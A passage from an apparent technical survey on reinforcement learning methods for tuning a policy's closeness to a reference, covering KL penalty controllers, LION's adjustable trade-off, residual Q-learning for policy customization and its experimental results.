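The scale of the reward sometimes cannot be recovered. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (2026) takes the change that reinforcement learning made to one language model and uses it as a reward for another. By the closed-form optimum, the log-ratio of the first model's probabilities after and before training equals r/β minus a constant, where r is the original reward and β is the penalty weight. r and β cannot be worked out separately from the two versions of the model, so the method adjusts the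 second model's penalty weight during training.

### Holding a target distance

Instead of guessing β, a developer can choose a target divergence and let a controller adjust β to meet it. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) gives a simple rule for this. After each update, the algorithm measures how far the new policy diverges from the policy just before the update. It halves β if the divergence is below the target divided by 1.5, and doubles β if it is above 1.5 times the target. This limits how fast the agent changes, but over thousands of updates it can still move a long way from where it started.

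To keep the agent close to the original, the controller has to measure the distance between them. *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing* (2022) does this for language models and compares the measured divergence with a target set by the user. The relative error is the divergence minus the target, divided by the target. The algorithm limits this error to ±0.2, then multiplies β by 1 + 0.2 × error, so β changes by at most 4% per update. Even if the divergence is ten times the target, β takes 18 updates to double. These small steps prevent sudden swings in β, but the divergence can stay above the target for a long time.

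*Pixelis* (2026), which trains a model to reason about images, uses a controller that also accounts for accumulated error and how fast the error is changing. It aims for 0.15 nats per token, within a corridor from 0.10 to 0.20. If the model hasn't moved far enough to reach the lower limit, β falls until it does, even if little reward is left to gain.

A controller solves the problem of reward scale, but someone still has to choose its target in nats, and the button-swap example showed that the number of nats is a poor guide to harm.

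### Who chooses the weight?

Developers usually set the balance by training several versions and comparing them. In *DyDexHandover* (2025), one simulated robot hand throws an object to another, and a penalty keeps the throwing policy close to a model of human throws. With the penalty's weight at zero, the thrower had the highest success rate in training but moved unnaturally. Larger weights lowered the success rate. The researchers chose 0.2 as a compromise, so anyone who later uses the policy gets their judgement about how human a throw should look.

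The balance is harder to choose in *offline reinforcement learning*, where an algorithm learns from recorded data and can't try policies on the real system. Every such algorithm has a setting for how closely the policy follows the behaviour in the data. The right value depends on where the algorithm's predictions become unreliable, which can't be fully determined from the data alone. *User-Interactive Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Swazinna, Udluft and Runkler, 2022) lets the person running the system choose the balance, instead of the developer. Its method, LION, trains one policy with an extra input λ between 0 and 1. At λ = 0 the policy should reproduce the original behaviour, and at λ = 1 it optimises only for predicted reward.

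Training has three stages:

1. A network learns to imitate the original policy from recorded states and actions.
2. Four dynamics models learn to predict the next state and reward from the same records.
3. The new policy practises inside the dynamics models. Each practice run starts from a recorded state with a random λ and lasts 100 steps.

At each step of a practice run, the algorithm takes the lowest of the four predicted rewards, which discourages the policy from exploiting one model's mistakes. It also computes the squared difference between the policy's action and the imitator's. The policy learns to maximise the discounted sum of

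λ · reward − (1 − λ) · squared difference

Dividing this objective by λ gives the usual reward minus a penalty, with a penalty weight of (1 − λ)/λ. That weight is 4 at λ = 0.2, 1 at λ = 0.5 and 0.25 at λ = 0.8. The researchers chose deterministic policies, which they thought practitioners would trust more, so they used squared distance between actions instead of KL divergence. They also scaled the rewards to be similar in size to the penalties.

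Two training choices made the policy faithful to the original at λ = 0. The researchers added a separate penalty at λ = 0 for deviating from the recorded actions, because practice runs drift into states absent from the data, where a policy can match the imitator and still depart from the original. They also drew λ from a distribution concentrated near 0 and 1. When they drew it uniformly, the policy at λ = 0 no longer matched the original's performance.

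The user starts at λ = 0, checks that the agent behaves as before, and raises λ in small steps. If performance drops or the behaviour becomes uncomfortable, the user immediately lowers λ again, without retraining.

Swazinna and colleagues tested LION on 16 datasets from the Industrial Benchmark, a simulated control problem with delayed effects, noise and hidden variables. The reward trades off fatigue against consumption, which usually move in opposite directions. Each dataset holds 100,000 steps from a bad, mediocre or optimised controller, with up to 100% of the actions replaced by random ones. On most datasets, performance rose to a single peak as λ increased and then fell, while distance from the original behaviour grew steadily. At its best λ, LION matched or beat the best existing method on 13 of the 16 datasets. The comparison somewhat favours LION, because its best λ was picked from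 many values using performance in the simulator, while the competing methods ran at their standard settings.

A fairer test of the idea is to tune λ as a cautious user would. The researchers raised λ in steps of 0.05 and stopped at the first drop in performance. For comparison, they applied similar rules to MOPO, an earlier method that they trained separately for each penalty weight, and to RvS, in which the user requests a particular return. Returns closer to zero are better.

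| Original controller | Final λ in LION | LION | MOPO | RvS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad, 40% random actions | 1.0 | −102.4 | −107.2 | −158.2 |
| Mediocre, no random actions | 0.2 | −70.8 | −87.8 | −86.6 |
| Optimised, 60% random actions | 0.35 | −58.9 | −72.4 | −61.9 |

The final λ ranged from 0.2 to 1.0, so a developer could hardly have picked one good default. MOPO's searches ended within one step of their starting point because separately trained policies behaved very differently even at neighbouring settings. LION uses a single network that has to interpolate between settings, so its behaviour changes more gradually. However, these results come from tests with a stopping rule rather than with people, who have their own ideas of what feels familiar.

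LION gets its imitator, dynamics models and starting states from logged data, so someone who has only a released policy would first have to run it and record what happens. The user can also change only how much weight the reward gets. What the reward measures is fixed in training, so a new preference, such as staying off the grass, would require retraining with a different reward. Long tasks are also difficult because errors in the dynamics models accumulate. A learned value function might have helped, but when the researchers tried one, the policy behaved the same at every λ.

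A person who supervises many machines may not have time to adjust λ for each one. Swazinna, Udluft and Runkler (2023) compared seven ways of searching for λ automatically on 19 datasets in *Automatic Trade-off Adaptation in Offline RL*. Stopping at the first drop in return gave the lowest final returns. Stopping only when the return fell below the original policy's gave nearly the best final returns and almost never did worse than the original policy during the search. However, this method was slow, and its results were considerably worse when the number of trials was limited. General-purpose optimisers worked better with few trials, but more of their trials did worse than the original policy. The choice of search method therefore depends on how serious a bad trial would be.

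### Changing the weight after training

In several other methods from 2025 and 2026, the balance can also be set once the agent is in use. *PCHC* (2026) is the closest to LION's design. It trains a humanoid robot's policy with a weight for each of several conflicting objectives as extra inputs, and draws the weights at random during training. A user can then set them freely, but only for objectives that the developers included.

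Frans, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Guidance Is a Controllable Policy Improvement Operator*, built the closed-form optimum into the way a policy generates actions. For tasks with many steps, they replace r_R in the formula with the *advantage*, Q(s,a) − V(s), which measures how much better an action is than the reference policy's average. Their policy turns random noise into an action through a series of small corrections. During training, the network sees each recorded action with a label for whether its advantage is at least zero, and a tenth of the time the label is missing. It thus learns one set of corrections for imitating all the data and another for imitating the good actions. At run time the agent uses

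(1 − w) · (corrections without a label) + w · (corrections for good actions)

In theory, the resulting policy is the reference policy multiplied by the probability of the "good" label raised to the power w. If that probability grew exponentially with the advantage, w would be exactly 1/β, and a user could move along the whole curve after a single training run. With a yes-or-no label, w should have no effect, because 0 and 1 stay the same when raised to any positive power. Frans and colleagues acknowledge this but report that changing w still improved performance in practice.

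A second version replaces the label with a goal and needs no value function. At w = 3, it succeeded 30% of the time in a giant maze, compared with 4% for ordinary goal-directed imitation, but in another maze it did worse, at 41% compared with 46%. All the tests were in simulation. *Latent Policy Steering through One-Step Flow Policies* (2026) found the method weaker than ones that optimise a policy directly against a Q-function, so the convenience of adjusting the weight at run time may mean giving up some performance.

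A control that changes behaviour at run time doesn't necessarily control fidelity to the old policy. *Policy Gradient Guidance Enables Test Time Control* (Qi, Tang and Zhu, 2025) describes a control that amplifies the difference between a policy's actions in the current state and its average tendencies over all states. At a setting of 1, the agent acts as trained. Agents could still handle simple balancing tasks at a setting of 20, but some simulated robots performed much worse at 1.3.

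In *When Policies Cannot Be Retrained*, Hossain, Basher and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of letting a user adjust the weight on a policy that must stay unchanged. They trained a second network ρ to favour actions that suit a new goal, and combined it with the original policy π as π(a)^c · ρ(a)^(1−c), where c runs from 0 to 1. The most likely action is the same as in the closed-form optimum with log ρ as the add-on reward and β = c/(1 − c), so c = 0.5 corresponds to β = 1 and c = 0.9 to β = 9.

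Even with the best setting for each case, the combination improved on the original policy in only 4 of 12 pairings of robot and goal, made no clear difference in 5 and did worse in 3. With policies cloned from data that included expert runs, it did worse in at least 8 of 9 pairings at every setting. One walking robot scored 4,920 with its original policy, but at c = 0.9 it fell over early and scored 78. Hossain and colleagues conclude that steering a policy already near its best can bring little improvement and can make the robot lose its balance.

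The combination protected against a bad second network. When that network was random, following it alone scored 86 on average, but the combination scored 1,500, slightly above the original's 1,411. An untrained network spreads its probability widely, so it has little influence on the combination at any given weight.

The number a user sets may also have no fixed relation to β. *PreferenceFlow* (2026) derives the closed-form optimum for a robot policy, then steers the policy with a separate weight chosen by trial. In *Steering Generative Robot Policies with Lexicographic Preferences* (2026), the best weight depended on the size of the steering steps. A weight of 1 was best at a step size of 8, but its success rate dropped to 55.6% at a step size of 32. The paper's alternative ranks the requirements in strict order of priority instead of weighting them against each other. This method was less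 sensitive to its settings than a weighted sum, though the paper claims no significant advantage in average success.

Other methods adjust the balance as the agent acts, without asking the user, as some language-model methods do during text generation. *Evaluation-Time Policy Switching for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) chooses at each step between a policy that imitates the recorded behaviour and an optimised policy. It lowers the optimised action's estimated value when the estimate is uncertain, and uses the imitated action if that action's value is then higher. *Transporting Unsecured Stacked Payloads with a Quadrupedal Robot via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a second network to set the weights of a four-legged robot's frozen policy according to the robot's current state. The network updates the weights less often than the policy acts, and a penalty on abrupt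 changes keeps the robot from switching unstably between priorities.

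## How can a preference be added without the original reward, data or value function?

The closed-form optimum π̂(a) ∝ π(a)·exp(r_R(a)/β) needs only the add-on reward and the old action probabilities, but it covers a single decision. In a longer task, the agent must also account for how each action later affects both the new preference and the original task. Residual Q-learning, which Li and colleagues introduced along with the problem of policy customization, handles longer tasks without the original reward or Q-function, both of which users often lack. It can do this because the reference policy's action probabilities already contain everything about the original reward that affects the customized policy.

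### How the unknown terms cancel

Two earlier equations describe the reference policy's soft Q-function:

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ·E[V(s′)]

Q(s,a) = α log π(a|s) + V(s)

The customized policy has its own soft Q-function Q̂ and soft value V̂, which belong to the combined reward:

Q̂(s,a) = ω·r(s,a) + r_R(s,a) + γ·E[V̂(s′)]

V̂(s) = α̂ log Σ exp(Q̂(s,a)/α̂)

Nobody can compute Q̂ from this without knowing r. Li and colleagues therefore work with the *residual Q-function*, the part of Q̂ that the reference policy doesn't already supply:

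Q_R(s,a) = Q̂(s,a) − ω·Q(s,a)

Writing out both terms on the right with their rewards makes ω·r appear twice with opposite signs, so it drops out:

Q_R(s,a) = r_R(s,a) + γ·E[V̂(s′) − ω·V(s′)]

The old soft value V is still unknown. But Q̂ is Q_R plus ω·Q, and the action probabilities give Q up to V. At the next state, therefore,

Q̂(s′,a′) = Q_R(s′,a′) + ωα log π(a′|s′) + ω·V(s′)

The last term is the same for every action a′. It passes through the exponential, the sum and the logarithm unchanged, so V̂(s′) contains exactly one ω·V(s′), and this cancels the one being subtracted. With ω′ written for ωα, the result is

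Q_R(s,a) = r_R(s,a) + γ·E[α̂ log Σ exp((Q_R(s′,a′) + ω′ log π(a′|s′))/α̂)]

The right-hand side contains only the add-on reward, the reference's log-probabilities and Q_R itself. An algorithm can start with a guess for Q_R and apply the equation repeatedly until the values settle. (Readers who check the paper will find one line in its appendix, the one that expresses r through the Q-function, with its signs reversed. The derivation in the main text is correct.)

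The customized policy follows directly:

π̂(a|s) ∝ exp((Q_R(s,a) + ω′ log π(a|s))/α̂)

When ω′ and α̂ are equal, this is the one-decision formula with Q_R in place of r_R. The agent multiplies each old probability by a factor that now reflects the action's long-run effect on the preference.

The cancellation requires the old and new tasks to have the same transitions and the same discount factor. A policy cloned from human drivers has no discount factor, so a user who picks one is making an assumption about how far ahead those drivers looked.

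Adamczyk, Arriojas and colleagues had already proved the same relation in *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022), for the case where ω is 1 and both policies have the same temperature. They assumed the old and new rewards were both known and wanted to learn the new task faster. Li and colleagues added the weights and used the relation where the original reward is missing.

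### What the fidelity weight means

To set ω, the importance of the original task, a user would need to know α, which can't be determined from a released policy. But ω and α appear in the update only as a product, so the user can tune that product, the *fidelity weight* ω′, without knowing either factor.

The drawback is that ω′ is hard to interpret. For GT Sophy, whose training temperature was 0.01, an ω′ of 0.01 would give the original reward a weight of 1, and an ω′ of 1 would give it a weight of 100. In their main experiments with reference policies trained by reinforcement learning, Li and colleagues knew α and set ω′ to the same value. Someone who customizes a cloned policy has no known α to start from and has to compare several values of ω′.

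The new policy also depends on the ratio of ω′ to α̂. If the add-on reward is zero everywhere, setting the two equal makes Q_R zero and leaves the policy unchanged, but any other ratio changes the behaviour even though the user has asked for no change. In the one-step corner example, keeping ω′ at 1 and lowering α̂ to 0.5 squares the old probabilities before rescaling them, so the agent cuts 88% of the time instead of 73%.

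### Why log π can stand in for the original reward

Combining the two expressions for the reference's Q-function gives its reward:

r(s,a) = α log π(a|s) + V(s) − γ·E[V(s′)]

So α log π is the original reward plus γ·E[V(s′)] − V(s), the discounted change in soft value that the action causes. Over a whole trajectory, the value added on arriving in a state is subtracted on leaving it, so only −V(s₀) remains. This term depends only on the starting state, so replacing r with α log π shifts the return of every policy by the same amount and leaves the best policy unchanged.

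Adding a term of this kind is called *reward shaping*. Ng, Harada and Russell showed in 1999 that it preserves the optimal policy in ordinary reinforcement learning, and Adamczyk and colleagues proved the same for maximum-entropy reinforcement learning.

Suppose an agent chooses between a safe corridor and one that leads to a room where it loses 10 points. With α = 1 and no discounting, the reference policy π takes the bad corridor about once in 22,000 attempts, so log π for that choice is about −10. Inside the room the agent has only one action, so log π is 0. The original reward subtracts the 10 points in the room, whereas log π subtracts them at the junction, where the agent can still avoid the loss.

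The customized policy is therefore also the maximum-entropy optimum for the reward r_R + ω′ log π, as Li and colleagues derive. However, when they trained a standard algorithm directly on such a reward, it failed to learn one of their tasks.

None of this reveals what the original reward was. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, proved that a known policy leaves the value function completely open. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) puts the result in a convenient form. The rewards compatible with π are exactly

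α log π(a|s) + f(s) − γ·E[f(s′)]

where f can be any function of the state (within mild technical limits). Someone who has GT Sophy's policy could not work out from it how Sony AI had scored the agent. For policy customization the ambiguity does no harm, because the candidates differ only by shaping and all lead to the same customized policy.

Using log π in place of the original reward can do harm if the environment changes. The average of f(s′) depends on the transition probabilities, so if an agent trained on a dry track were moved to a wet one, log π would still reflect which actions were worth taking on the dry track and would no longer equal the original reward plus a shaping term.

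### Two steps, and two ways to combine values

Training a separate agent on r_R alone and adding its Q-function to the reference's fails, although it looks easier. A two-step example with all weights equal to 1 and no discounting shows why.

The reference policy goes left or right with equal probability. On the left, one action earns an add-on reward of 2, but the reference takes it only 1% of the time and otherwise takes an action that earns nothing. On the right, the only action earns 0.5.

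Residual Q-learning works backwards from the second step:

- Left is worth log(0.01·e² + 0.99·e⁰) ≈ 0.06.
- Right is worth log(e^0.5) = 0.5.

Left has a low value because the agent would have to move far from the reference policy to collect the 2 points reliably. If we weight the even split by these values, the agent goes left 39% of the time.

The separately trained agent has no information about the reference's action probabilities, so it values going left at log(e² + e⁰) ≈ 2.13. When its values are added to the reference's, the combined agent goes left 84% of the time. After going left, the combined agent again takes the reference's probabilities into account, and it chooses the rewarding action only 7% of the time.

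| | Reference | Residual Q-learning | Adding separate values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes left | 50% | 39% | 84% |
| Takes the rewarding action once there | 1% | 7% | 7% |
| Expected add-on reward | 0.26 | 0.36 | 0.20 |
| KL from the reference (nats) | 0 | 0.05 | 0.31 |

Adding the values produces a policy that is about six times as far from the reference and satisfies the preference less well than the unmodified agent did.

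Hunt, Barreto and colleagues (2018), in *Composing Entropic Policies using Divergence Correction*, studied this error for weighted averages of two rewards and called it *compositional optimism*. Adding the Q-functions assumes that the agent can achieve the best return on both tasks at once, so the combined value is never too low and is often too high. They prove that subtracting a correction gives the optimal value. The correction is larger the more the two policies disagree in later states, so it is small for tasks that call for similar behaviour. In the example, the sum is badly wrong on the left, where the policies disagree sharply.

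### Training the residual Q-function

When there are only a few discrete actions, Li and colleagues use *residual soft Q-learning*, in which a neural network estimates Q_R for each action. The agent acts in the environment and stores each state, action, add-on reward and next state. The algorithm then draws stored steps at random and computes the right-hand side of the update for each one, which serves as the target for the network's estimate. It uses a slowly changing copy of the network to compute the target, so that the target doesn't shift with every adjustment. Li and colleagues implemented this by changing the target in a standard Q-learning program.

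Continuous actions such as steering angles turn the sum over actions into an integral that is usually too hard to compute. *Residual soft actor-critic* trains a second network to be the customized policy, and alternates between two updates:

1. The Q_R network moves towards r_R plus the discounted average of Q_R(s′,a′) + ω′ log π(a′|s′) − α̂ log π̂(a′|s′), where the actions a′ come from the current customized policy.
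2. The policy network moves towards actions with a high Q_R + ω′ log π, while the term −α̂ log π̂ keeps it from settling on a single action too early.

In a parking task, Li and colleagues multiplied ω′ by ten for the first 100,000 steps so that the new policy began by copying the old one. This made training faster and more stable. Another version of the method replaces training with a tree search that is done while the agent runs.

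The paper calls the trained versions "offline" customization, meaning that the change happens before the agent goes into use. The agent still practises in the environment. The customized policies used the same training settings as the references, which trained for between 100,000 and 800,000 steps. The experiments therefore show that a developer can do without the original reward, but they give little reason to expect shorter practice. Adamczyk and colleagues found that an algorithm can also learn the correction from recordings of the old task, relabelled with new rewards, though the user may not have those recordings.

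### When the reference has no usable probabilities

Residual Q-learning also has to evaluate log π(a|s) for actions the new agent tries. Many recent robot policies can't provide this because they generate an action by refining random noise, which makes the probability of a particular action impractical to compute. *Hierarchical Residual Policy Learning for Real-World Mobile Manipulation with Sparse Human Guidance* notes that the workarounds tend to require changes specific to one kind of model.

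*Residual Off-Policy RL for Finetuning Behavior Cloning Policies* (Ankile, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) uses residual reinforcement learning, which adds a learned correction to the existing policy's actions and so doesn't need its action probabilities. But the method learns the correction from a reward for the task itself. If the reward covered only the new preference, the objective would not represent the old task.

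In *Coherent Off-Policy Improvement of Large Behavior Models with Learned Rewards*, Scherer, Watson and colleagues (2026) wanted to improve π0.5, a large robot-control model. They trained a much smaller policy as a stand-in, using behaviour cloning on the same kind of demonstrations. Unlike π0.5, the small policy has usable probabilities, and they use its log-probability relative to a uniform policy as the reward for further training. The robot executes the average of the two policies' actions.

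On six simulated manipulation tasks, this method was the only one tested whose performance never fell below the original model's at the start of training. It reached at least 90% success on five tasks, including a threading task where it raised success from 14% to 92%. It made no significant progress on the sixth, a long assembly task. The correction method of Ankile and colleagues was the strongest competitor and did better on one task, but its performance dropped early in training on four tasks.

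These results support using log π as a reward in practice, in both large and small models. They don't test policy customization, because the goal was to improve performance on the demonstrated task, with no added preference. The stand-in helps a user who lacks action probabilities, but it requires demonstrations, so it doesn't help a user who lacks data.

### What happened in the experiments

Li and colleagues tested residual Q-learning on four simulated tasks:

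- In *CartPole*, a cart balances a pole, and the new preference is to stay near the centre of the track.
- In *Mountain Car*, a car climbs out of a valley using as little energy as possible, and the preference is to avoid pushing backwards.
- In *Highway*, a car drives through traffic without a collision, and the preference is to keep to the rightmost lane.
- In *Parking*, a car stops in a target slot, and the preference is to avoid touching the slot boundaries.

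For each task, they trained one reference by reinforcement learning and a second by imitating the first. They could therefore measure results with the original reward, but the customization didn't use it. As a benchmark, they trained another agent from scratch on both rewards.

| Task and reference | Success on the original task | Measure of the preference | Measure for the benchmark agent |
|---|---|---|---|
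| CartPole, reinforcement learning | 100% → 100% | Distance from centre 0.15 → 0.05 | 0.05 |
| CartPole, imitation | 100% → 100% | 0.19 → 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Mountain Car, reinforcement learning | 100% → 100% | Backward pushes 42.3 → 37.9 | 27.9 |
| Mountain Car, imitation | 100% → 100% | 64.4 → 41.1 | 27.9 |
| Highway, reinforcement learning | 97.2% → 97.2% | Lane position 0.46 → 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Highway, imitation | 96.0% → 93.0% | 0.50 → 0.99 | 0.97 |
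| Parking, reinforcement learning | 99.1% → 98.7% | No boundary touched 57.6% → 96.1% | 74.2% |
| Parking, imitation | 70.9% → 83.6% | 11.3% → 66.1% | 74.2% |

The preference measure improved in every row. Li and colleagues also conclude that the customized policies performed as well as before on the original tasks. That is fair for most rows, but too generous for the imitation-trained Highway agent, whose share of drives with a collision rose from 4% to 7%. Its average original reward still rose slightly, from 40.0 to 40.4, but that reward also includes a bonus for speed and subtracts only 0.5 for a collision.

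With discrete actions, in CartPole and Highway, the customized agents behaved much like the benchmark, as the theory predicts, since both have the same optimum. With continuous actions, they matched it less closely. In Mountain Car, the agent customized from the reinforcement-learning reference reduced backward pushes by only about 30% as much as the benchmark did. In Parking, the corresponding agent respected the boundaries far more often than the benchmark but had a slightly worse combined reward, −7.63 compared with −7.19. Li and colleagues attribute the differences mainly to approximation errors in the networks.

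Adding the new preference made the imitation-trained Parking agent better at its original task. The agent had been poor at stopping precisely in the slot, and the penalty for crossing the boundaries kept it inside the slot once it arrived. The preference happened to include information about the original goal that the agent had not learned through imitation.

Li and colleagues also tested a greedy alternative, which combines log π with a Q-function for the add-on reward alone. They describe it as equivalent to adding the two optimal Q-functions, but its update rule evaluates the add-on reward under the current combined policy, so it should be less optimistic than the sum in the two-step example. It still doesn't account for how far the agent must later depart from the reference.

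| Parking agent | Success | No boundary touched |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning reference | 99.1% | 57.6% |
| Greedy | 84.1% | 70.4% |
| Residual Q-learning | 98.7% | 96.1% |
| Imitation reference | 70.9% | 11.3% |
| Greedy | 69.1% | 48.8% |
| Residual Q-learning | 83.6% | 66.1% |

In one recorded example, the greedy car got stuck and never reached its slot, while the car trained with residual Q-learning found a new route that touched no boundaries. The two methods were much closer in Mountain Car, at 39.5 and 37.9 backward pushes from the reinforcement-learning reference, so most of the evidence for a difference between them comes from Parking. The greedy agents' average original reward in Parking was slightly better than that of the reinforcement-learning reference, −7.38 compared with −7.60, so residual Q-learning's advantage on the original task is that the car finishes parking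 more often.

A second comparison used simulated walking robots. Ant and Humanoid had to move sideways as well as forwards, and Hopper had to jump higher. The table gives the average combined reward.

| Robot and reference | Reference | Greedy | Residual Q-learning | Benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, reinforcement learning | 5,587 | 6,373 | 6,913 | 6,642 |
| Ant, imitation | 5,281 | 6,050 | 6,760 | 6,642 |
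| Humanoid, reinforcement learning | 5,515 | 6,210 | 6,127 | 5,772 |
| Humanoid, behaviour cloning | 4,849 | 9,307 | 7,610 | 5,772 |
| Hopper, reinforcement learning | 4,439 | 4,662 | 4,798 | 4,699 |
| Hopper, imitation | 3,828 | 4,620 | 4,705 | 4,699 |

Residual Q-learning did better than the greedy method in four of the six cases. The paper mentions only the cloned Humanoid as an exception, but in its reported results the greedy method also scored slightly higher for the Humanoid trained by reinforcement learning, though with much more variation between episodes. The benchmark, which was trained from scratch on the full reward, scored lowest of the three trained Humanoid agents, so its score is not an upper limit.

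### Weak references and unfamiliar states

The reference policy for the cloned Humanoid was a poor record of the original task. Li and colleagues used behaviour cloning because their usual imitation method failed on this robot, and the resulting policy lacked the spread of probabilities expected of a maximum-entropy policy. The greedy agent scored 6,586 on the original task, compared with 4,874 for the reference and 5,207 for residual Q-learning. Residual Q-learning treats the reference's choices as evidence of what the original task rewards, so it can preserve flaws that a less faithful method would drop.

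A reference policy can also perform well and still be uninformative. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that a policy which always takes the best action shows nothing about how the other actions compare with each other. The same is true of a policy that usually takes the best action and otherwise picks at random. If such a policy takes the best action 96% of the time and each of four others 1% of the time, log π is the same for a slightly slower lane change as for driving into a wall. Residual Q-learning would run without an error message and could choose to drive into the wall if the add-on reward favoured it.

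*The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* tests the dependence on the reference more directly. Its method, RIFT, applies residual Q-learning with an add-on reward of −1 whenever a simulated supervisor presses an emergency stop, and 0 otherwise. In one test, the supervisor stopped a simulated lunar lander that descended too fast near the ground. An agent trained only to avoid stops learned to stay away from the ground, while the agent trained with RIFT avoided stops and still landed, because log π favoured landing. RIFT's advantage over training without the reference was largest when the reference was good and the stops gave little information about the task.

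The researchers then trained a reference from scratch on the stop signal alone. It should not help, because its probabilities contained nothing that the add-on reward didn't already provide. It landed successfully in nearly half its attempts, and RIFT left that rate almost unchanged. A reference's success rate is therefore a poor guide to its usefulness, which depends on whether its probabilities contain information about the original task that the add-on reward lacks.

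With a useful reference, RIFT performed close to its best across a tenfold to hundredfold range of weights. This is encouraging for users who don't know α, but the supervisors were all simulated and the add-on reward was unusually simple.

A customized agent also reaches states that the reference policy rarely visited, where the reference's probabilities may be unreliable. Li and colleagues name this as a limitation of their method, which requires the reference to indicate good behaviour in the states the new policy visits. For a car that now keeps right, these states include merges and exits that the old car seldom encountered.

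Rudner and colleagues found that uncertainty collapses in cloned policies, which would be especially damaging in residual soft actor-critic. They studied KL penalties, but this method uses log π in both of its updates, so an overconfident reference would distort the estimated Q_R as well as the policy. In their tests, replacing the bell curve with a Laplace distribution, which gives more probability to distant actions, reduced the problem but did not remove it.

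In *Coherent Soft Imitation Learning*, Watson, Huang and Heess (2023) designed the cloned policy to revert to a uniform policy p away from the demonstrations, so that it would behave better in unfamiliar states. Their reward is α·[log π(a|s) − log p(a|s)], where π is the cloned policy. In familiar states, the reward is positive for demonstrated actions and negative for others. In unfamiliar states, it is zero for every action, so the agent has to return to familiar states to get positive reward. Scherer and colleagues later used this reward with π0.5.

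Combining this design with an add-on reward would leave the preference as the only immediate guide in an unfamiliar state. This is safer than confidently steering the agent towards a meaningless action, but it removes the original task's influence where the agent has least experience. Scherer and colleagues also warn that the design's reward reinforces whatever the demonstrators did, including hesitation.

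The successors to residual Q-learning mostly keep its treatment of log π. *MEReQ* estimates the add-on reward from human corrections before applying the same update, and Wang and colleagues extend the idea to methods that adjust a policy directly without learning a Q-function. Both still depend on the reference policy to represent the original task.

As a partial remedy, Li and colleagues suggest including in the add-on reward any part of the original goal that the user can state. Nobody can list everything human drivers care about, but it is safe to assume they want to avoid collisions. The improvement in the imitation-trained Parking agent suggests that this can work. Some double counting is likely, though, because a good reference's log-probabilities already penalise actions that lead to collisions. Adding a collision penalty gives collision avoidance more weight relative to everything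 else the reference does well.

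## Does a closeness penalty only limit change, or does it carry the original goal?

Residual Q-learning uses log π in place of the original reward. A KL penalty also contains log π, because KL(π̂‖π) is the average of log π̂ − log π over the new policy's actions. In *Residual Policy Gradient*, Wang and colleagues argue that, under certain assumptions, an agent trained with this penalty pursues the original goal and the new preference together. Most developers who use such a penalty think of it only as a way to stop the agent from drifting too far.

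The difference matters to someone who has only a released policy. A penalty that only limits change keeps the agent near its old actions, while one that carried the original goal would also distinguish departures that do little harm to the old task from those that would ruin it.

### The penalty as a restraint

The penalty comes from KL control, a branch of control theory. In *Linearly-solvable Markov decision problems* (2006), Todorov considered a system that moves between states at random when left alone, such as a random walk on a grid. A controller may rescale the probabilities of these moves, but it can't create moves that the system never makes on its own. It is penalized by q(i) for being in state i, plus the KL divergence between the rescaled probabilities and the original ones. In a 2009 paper, Todorov described this divergence as a measure of how "large" an action is.

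Part of the appeal was mathematical. If v(j) is the cost still to come from state j, the best controlled probability of moving there is proportional to the original probability times exp(−v(j)). With z = exp(−v), the equation for the values becomes linear:

z(i) = exp(−q(i)) · Σ p(j|i)·z(j)

Here the divergence only penalizes interference with the uncontrolled system. It does not preserve a purpose or skill, because the system is not treated as having a purpose and a random walk has no skill.

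*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the objective from this work to the fine-tuning of language models, where a trained model replaces the random walk. Without the penalty, the objective doesn't depend on that model, which makes forgetting more likely. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the practitioner's intuition that the starting model has a style worth staying close to. Cohen and colleagues sum up the idea of staying close as "Don't do anything I wouldn't do". *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes a penalty for making unlikely responses more likely, and warns that without it, training can collapse onto a few responses that exploit errors in the learned reward.

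Much of this reasoning assumes that the new reward may not cover everything the developer wants. If it did, the penalty would have little left to protect.

### The penalty as a sum of goals

An agent trained with a KL penalty of weight β in effect receives this reward at each step:

r_R(s,a) + β log π(a|s) − β log π̂(a|s)

Wang and colleagues separate the two logarithms. The average of −β log π̂ over the agent's own actions is β times the entropy, which is the randomness bonus of a maximum-entropy policy at temperature β. The remaining terms form the reward r_R + β log π. This step holds for any reference policy, and *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) uses the same rewriting for language-model agents.

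The next step needs an assumption, namely that the reference is an optimal maximum-entropy policy for the original reward r at temperature α. In that case α log π equals r plus a shaping term that doesn't affect which policy is best. Multiplying by β/α turns β log π into (β/α)·r plus another harmless shaping term. The best penalised agent is therefore the maximum-entropy policy, at temperature β, for the reward

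(β/α)·r + r_R

Wang and colleagues state the case β = α, in which the two rewards add. Dividing the general objective by β gives the equivalent form r/α + r_R/β at temperature 1. Raising β therefore reduces the weight on the new preference, r_R, while the weight on the original goal, r, stays at 1/α, as set when the reference policy was trained.

The delivery agent picks routes A, B and C with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. If α is 1, its original reward for A exceeds its reward for B by log(0.7/0.2), or 1.25. When β is 1, a bonus of 1 for B still leaves A ahead by 0.25, so the agent picks A more often than B, 52% of the time compared with 40%.

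When the environment is random, the equivalence holds only on average. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* points out that the value terms along a single run then no longer cancel, so log π can't be used to calculate that run's exact reward. This does no harm in training, since the agent maximises an average.

Given a suitable reference, both readings describe the same objective and the same best policy, so no test of a perfectly trained agent could distinguish them. But they imply different choices of β. On the restraint reading, a developer can lower β as the new reward becomes more trustworthy. On the sum reading, the new reward may be entirely correct and still incomplete. For example, r_R can correctly capture a user's wish to keep GT Sophy off the grass without rewarding it for driving fast. Lowering β because r_R is reliable would then weaken the only term that represents the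 race.

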